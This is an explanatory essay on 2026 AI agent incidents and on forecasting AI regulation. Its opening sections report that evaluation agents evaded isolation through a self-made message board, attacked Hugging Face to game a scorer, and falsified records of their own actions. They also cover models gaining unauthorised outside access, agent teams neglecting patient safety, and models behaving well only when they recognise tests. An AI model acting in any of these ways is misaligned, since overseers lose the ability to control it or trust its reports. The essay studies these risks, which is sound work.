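In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that asks AI agents to break into test software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that the agents had set up themselves, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

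The trouble started with tasks that were impossible by mistake. An agent assigned one of them opened the board on the evening of 8 July, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it. They soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check for cheating and reject those answers. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. According to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

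About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most 3.5% of all agents joined. A tester who ran single agents in real isolation would have measured neither figure, because those agents could not have found a board. Many agents had at least three things in common: impossible tasks, a mistaken belief about the scorer, and a system for reaching one another. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model.

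The failure then spread from agent to agent, much as protest did in 2011. Agents that joined later found methods, data and instructions already available. During its active periods, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

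In a simple model of such influence, if each agent that goes wrong draws in 0.5 others on average, the expected total from one initial failure is two. At 0.9 it is ten, and above 1 failures can spread until no unaffected agents remain. A test that measured how often agents start to misbehave, but not how easily others follow, could therefore miss most of the danger.

There had been earlier signs, as OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that period or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and so many were long that they needed help reading them from AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every case the investigators saw was small, but companies rely mainly on transcripts to find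 failures.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought its model Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases. It then found a fourth in relevant transcripts that it had missed. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

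The failure rate depends on the reference class, as it does for civil wars. Three cases in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The lower rate is almost no help in judging what happens when a model in a cybersecurity test can reach the internet, because most of the 481 million transcripts did not come from such tests.

All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the open internet while telling Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this mistake was a better explanation than misaligned goals, but later withdrew the claim, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A forecaster can account for both explanations, because the risk is the probability that somebody makes such a mistake multiplied by the probability that the model then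 does harm. Testing the model helps estimate only the second probability.

### Why teams of agents can be less safe than one

Agents can also behave worse together than alone when cooperating on an ordinary job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would cost about $1,445 per patient even with a perfect program, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

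Teams of agents gave more weight to cost than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Programmers in the teams kept to their own part, so often none of them ran the finished program on real data, and those who saw that it missed patients were less likely to fix it. The table shows how much several changes improved on the ordinary team, and how much of the improvement remained after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

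| Compared with the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both the safety lead and the document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is a correlation, and the AI model that judged whether the behaviours occurred knew how each run had ended. The evidence for the safety lead is stronger, because the researchers changed who was responsible and safety improved. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the programmers more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and the gain from the group chat was not statistically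 significant.

Diffusion of responsibility explained less in another task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. These results were a badly misleading guide to the sepsis task, because they made Mythos Preview look like the safest model to use in a team. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, so the size of the gap in other companies' models is unknown.

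The programmers on the sepsis teams did too little outside their assigned work, while the message-board agents that attacked Hugging Face did far too much. Tests of single agents would not have predicted either failure.

### Whether tests would detect a higher risk

Companies cannot wait for the most serious failures to happen and then count them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with those the developers intended. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training, and direct tests.

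Such an argument is weaker if these lines of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. If each of the four independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could make several of them misleading at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities or tendencies will change suddenly as they get larger. The rule of three also gives a looser limit when a model recognises tests. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, 10,000 tests without a failure count as only 1,000, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 330.

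Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

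Outside reviewers have so far agreed more with Anthropic's conclusion than with its reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from models speeding up AI research was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the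 safeguards or to training meant to align the models. Limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for long, since the length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

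## Sudden change in AI governance

Anthropic voluntarily let METR review its risk report. Governments will determine whether other companies have to accept such reviews, and they tend to leave a policy almost unchanged for years and then change it a great deal at once. Forecasters of AI regulation therefore have few past events to learn from, much like forecasters of coups.

### Why policy jumps

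From the late 1950s, most political scientists thought that government budgets change gradually because officials start from last year's allocation and share out any increase fairly evenly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued that this describes budgets badly. The distribution of annual changes has a tall central peak and heavy tails, with more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same pattern, a power law, in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary.

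Jones (2003) attributes sudden policy change to friction, the obstacles that political institutions place between pressure for change and action. A US bill must get through committee, win a majority in each house and usually get the president's signature. Pressure builds without visible effect until it can overcome these obstacles, and then policy changes a lot. Jones found heavy tails in all 15 sets of US data examined, which covered budgets, other parts of policymaking, election results and stock returns.

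For example, suppose that each year a coin toss moves public opinion one step towards stricter or looser rules. Without friction, the law would move one step every year. If legislators instead act only when the law is five steps away from public opinion, and then close the whole gap, the law changes once in 25 years on average, by five steps each time.

The average chance of a change is 4% a year, but it is 50% when the gap is four steps and zero when it is smaller. If an accident adds two steps of pressure for stricter rules, it brings a new law only if the gap in that direction was already three or four steps, which happens about 12% of the time. Otherwise nothing visible happens, but the next accident needs to add less pressure to bring a new law. A forecaster who knew the size of the gap could predict changes well, but a gap of zero and a gap of three look the same from the outside.

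Public demands that are stable in some periods and volatile in others would produce heavy tails in policy changes even without friction. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* points out that the usual argument for friction assumes public demands vary by the same amount in every period, whereas survey answers are more volatile in some periods than in others. But Baumgartner (2009) found that, within each country studied, policy changes had heavier tails in institutions with higher decision costs. Institutions in the same country face much the same public, so friction probably explains at least part of the pattern.

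### Accidents that changed the law

Well-known accidents in finance and nuclear power had very different legal consequences.

| Event | What legislators did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, December 2001 | US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts | 8 months |
| Bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | US Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act on banking | 22 months |
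| Near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998 | In 2000, US Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation | No tightening until after 2008 |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | Germany voted to close all its reactors by 2022 | Under 4 months |
| The same | Japan created a new nuclear regulator | 15 months |
| The same | US Congress passed no major law, though the US regulator ordered safety upgrades | Never |

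Germany responded fastest to the Fukushima accident, though it was far away. It had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and only months before the accident its government had extended the reactors' lives despite strong opposition. The gap described in the example was therefore already wide in Germany.

Enron's collapse led to a new law only after a second shock. The House of Representatives had passed a fairly weak bill in April 2002, but the Senate had not voted on its own when the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June to hiding billions of dollars in costs. The president signed the final law five weeks after WorldCom's admission and eight months after Enron's collapse, so the speed of the response depends on which shock one counts from.

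A base rate taken from cases like these would be too high, because people remember accidents partly for the laws that followed. Suppose that 10 of 100 serious accidents lead to a new law, and that people still talk about eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Then eight of the 17 remembered accidents, or 47%, led to a law, although the true rate is 10%. AI Impacts' list of inventions that might have caused jumps in progress had the same bias.

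Famous accidents tend to be the most harmful, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The closest precedent may be the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, which also exposed a danger without doing much harm to the public. Congress loosened the rules on derivatives two years later.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board lost control of the company in less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman had only minutes' notice. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend the directors discussed bringing Altman back, but on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then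 hired Altman and Brockman. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, with a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

About 500 OpenAI employees had signed the staff letter when it became public on Monday morning, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Updates in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* put the count above 650 at 11:45, 700 at 14:11 and 737 at 18:58. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), up from about 65% of staff that morning to 97%.

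The OpenAI employees' letter looks like a threshold cascade of the kind Granovetter described, and its terms made thresholds low. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who did. Each new signature also made it less likely that the board would hold out and that anyone would have to leave. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in Sam Altman's dismissal, also signed.

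The counts alone cannot prove a cascade. If 97% of employees had wanted Altman back from the start, they would have signed in any order, and the total would have climbed in much the same way while people woke up and read the letter. The first few people signed before outsiders were counting. They may not have acted spontaneously either, since Fortune (2023) reported that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the petition.

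Forecasters did not predict Altman's dismissal. A market on his job had been open since September on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) reports that the market's price was steady until it collapsed on the day of the firing. The steady price was not necessarily a mistake, because a few directors made the decision in secret. Outsiders could know only the conditions that allowed it, such as the board's power to dismiss the chief executive without warning.

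By the next day the shock was public, but forecasters misjudged its outcome too. *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*, a blog post from 18 November, summarised the market odds, which made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the favourite for permanent chief executive and implied that Altman would probably not return within a year.

The prices below come from CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) and a trader's comment on Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*. Altman returned and was still chief executive at the end of 2024. On the 0 to 1 Brier scale, a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

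| When | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Sunday, 19 November | Altman returns (Polymarket) | 10% | 0.81 |
| Midday Monday | The same | 18% | 0.67 |
| Late Monday | The same | 55% | 0.20 |
| During the crisis | Altman is chief executive at the end of 2024 (Manifold) | 11% | 0.79 |

All four forecasts are about the same man's return to the same job, so they are closer to one test than to four. A 10% chance may also have been reasonable on Sunday night, just after the board had appointed someone else. The price at midday on Monday is harder to defend, because around 650 employees, more than four in five, had by then publicly threatened to leave, and the board would have had little left to govern without them. Traders had raised the price by the evening.

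A correct final forecast is weak evidence of foresight. On Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?*, 179 forecasters ended at 99%, but without the dates of their earlier forecasts, we can't tell whether they predicted his return or updated after reading about it.

### July to December 2026

The attack on Hugging Face set off a longer crisis that involved several companies, the White House and Congress. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint appeal to the US government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the appeal, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly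 to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a threshold model, a public statement works this way, by changing what each person expects the others to do.

Stan counted 1,134 of the 2026 signatories on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. By contrast, the OpenAI letter of 2023 grew by almost half in a day. The 2026 signatories were also a small share of their companies' staff. They had no deadline and made no threat, and the decision was up to a government instead of their own board.

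On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

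- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

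Amodei also forecast that at some point between March and September 2027, a swarm like this might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. This forecast will be hard to score, because if nothing of the kind happens by September 2027, that could mean either that models weren't capable enough or that they were capable but better behaved.

Within two days the heads of other large AI companies had backed the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Others objected. Anthropic would gain if rules held back its competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a second plan that Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That plan included a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version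 of the limit internally, and that Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had disagreed all year about China and open models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

Some changes needed no new law. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor in November. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, which gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

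Congress moved more slowly. On 23 July, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would have required audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards and no weakening of state laws, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

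*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious bills that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, is not formally on it.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
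- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### What bettors expected

Polymarket let people bet on whether the United States would enact an AI safety law by the end of 2026. The price was 28% in mid-May, according to Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and 13% on 30 May, according to Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026). ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* shows 9% around 3 June. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a similar Kalshi contract at 32% in mid-March. No such law has been enacted and four weeks of the year remain, so the scores for these forecasts are still provisional.

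| Date in 2026 | Platform | Price | Brier score if no law passes | Brier score if one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Kalshi | 32% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Mid-May | Polymarket | 28% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 30 May | Polymarket | 13% | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| About 3 June | Polymarket | 9% | 0.01 | 0.83 |

These prices predate the July attack, so they reflect how much friction bettors expected in normal times. They were probably right to expect a lot. But the Polymarket price is weak evidence of anyone's considered opinion. It fell from 28% to 9% while total trading rose only from $98,173 to about $99,000, so one person with a thousand dollars could have caused the whole drop.

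If the 9% estimate was right in June and the daily chance of a law stayed the same, the remaining chance of a law in 2026 would be about 1% on 4 December. Anyone who claims that the summer's events made a law in 2026 more likely needs a reason to give a higher estimate.

The contracts also don't cover most of what happened. Both pay only if a law bans or restricts AI systems, for example by limiting their training or use. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and incident reports, might not have triggered either contract even if it had become law. The lawsuit, the shelved model and the White House's audit deadline would not trigger them either.

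### Whether the next incident would bring a law

A bill usually has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the White House. If the chance at each stage is 50%, the chance of a law is about 6%. An incident that makes committee approval certain but changes nothing else raises it to 12.5%. An incident that frightens everyone, so that each stage becomes 80% likely, raises it to about 41%. Rapid regulation after a single disaster is possible even where ordinary bills nearly always fail, because a big enough shock can shift votes at every stage at once.

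Events since July give some support to this view. Politicians had moved within months from vague concern to detailed bills, so legislation would be ready to pass when the next incident occurred. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. This was the easiest of the year's political shocks to forecast, because the date was fixed and pollsters could ask people how they would vote. A month earlier, Hashim and Irwin (2026) had called the victory increasingly likely in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

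The case for friction is that the bills have become more ambitious but still lack the votes to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the president to veto a heavy-handed bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. The administration's position is less clear than that suggests. Hashim and colleagues think that the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would, in effect, write the administration's current practice into law. If so, the president may object more to being bound by the requirement than to its substance. Executive action can also reduce the pressure for a law, since members of Congress can say that someone is already dealing with the problem.

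The absence of a law by December is only weak evidence about whether the attack made one more likely. Suppose a forecaster in July thought it equally likely that the attack had raised the chance of a law to 50% within eight months, about the time one took after Enron, or that the chance had stayed at 5% a year. Five months without a law should lower the probability of the first possibility only from 50% to about 40%. If there is still no law at the end of 2027, it should fall to about 19%.

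Other evidence will come sooner. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals will have to reintroduce them in the next one. More Republican sponsors, an early vote on the House floor, or a delay much shorter than the SAFE AI Act's 18 months would suggest that friction is weakening. If the same sponsors reintroduce the same bills and these stay in committee until the summer, the shock has probably been too small to overcome that friction.

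A second incident about as serious as the first would be the most informative test of whether pressure accumulates, as Jones's account implies. If it does, Congress should react more strongly than it did in 2026, just as it reacted more strongly to WorldCom than it had to Enron. If Congress reacts about as strongly as before, or less, the pressure from July has faded, and a forecaster should return to a low base rate.
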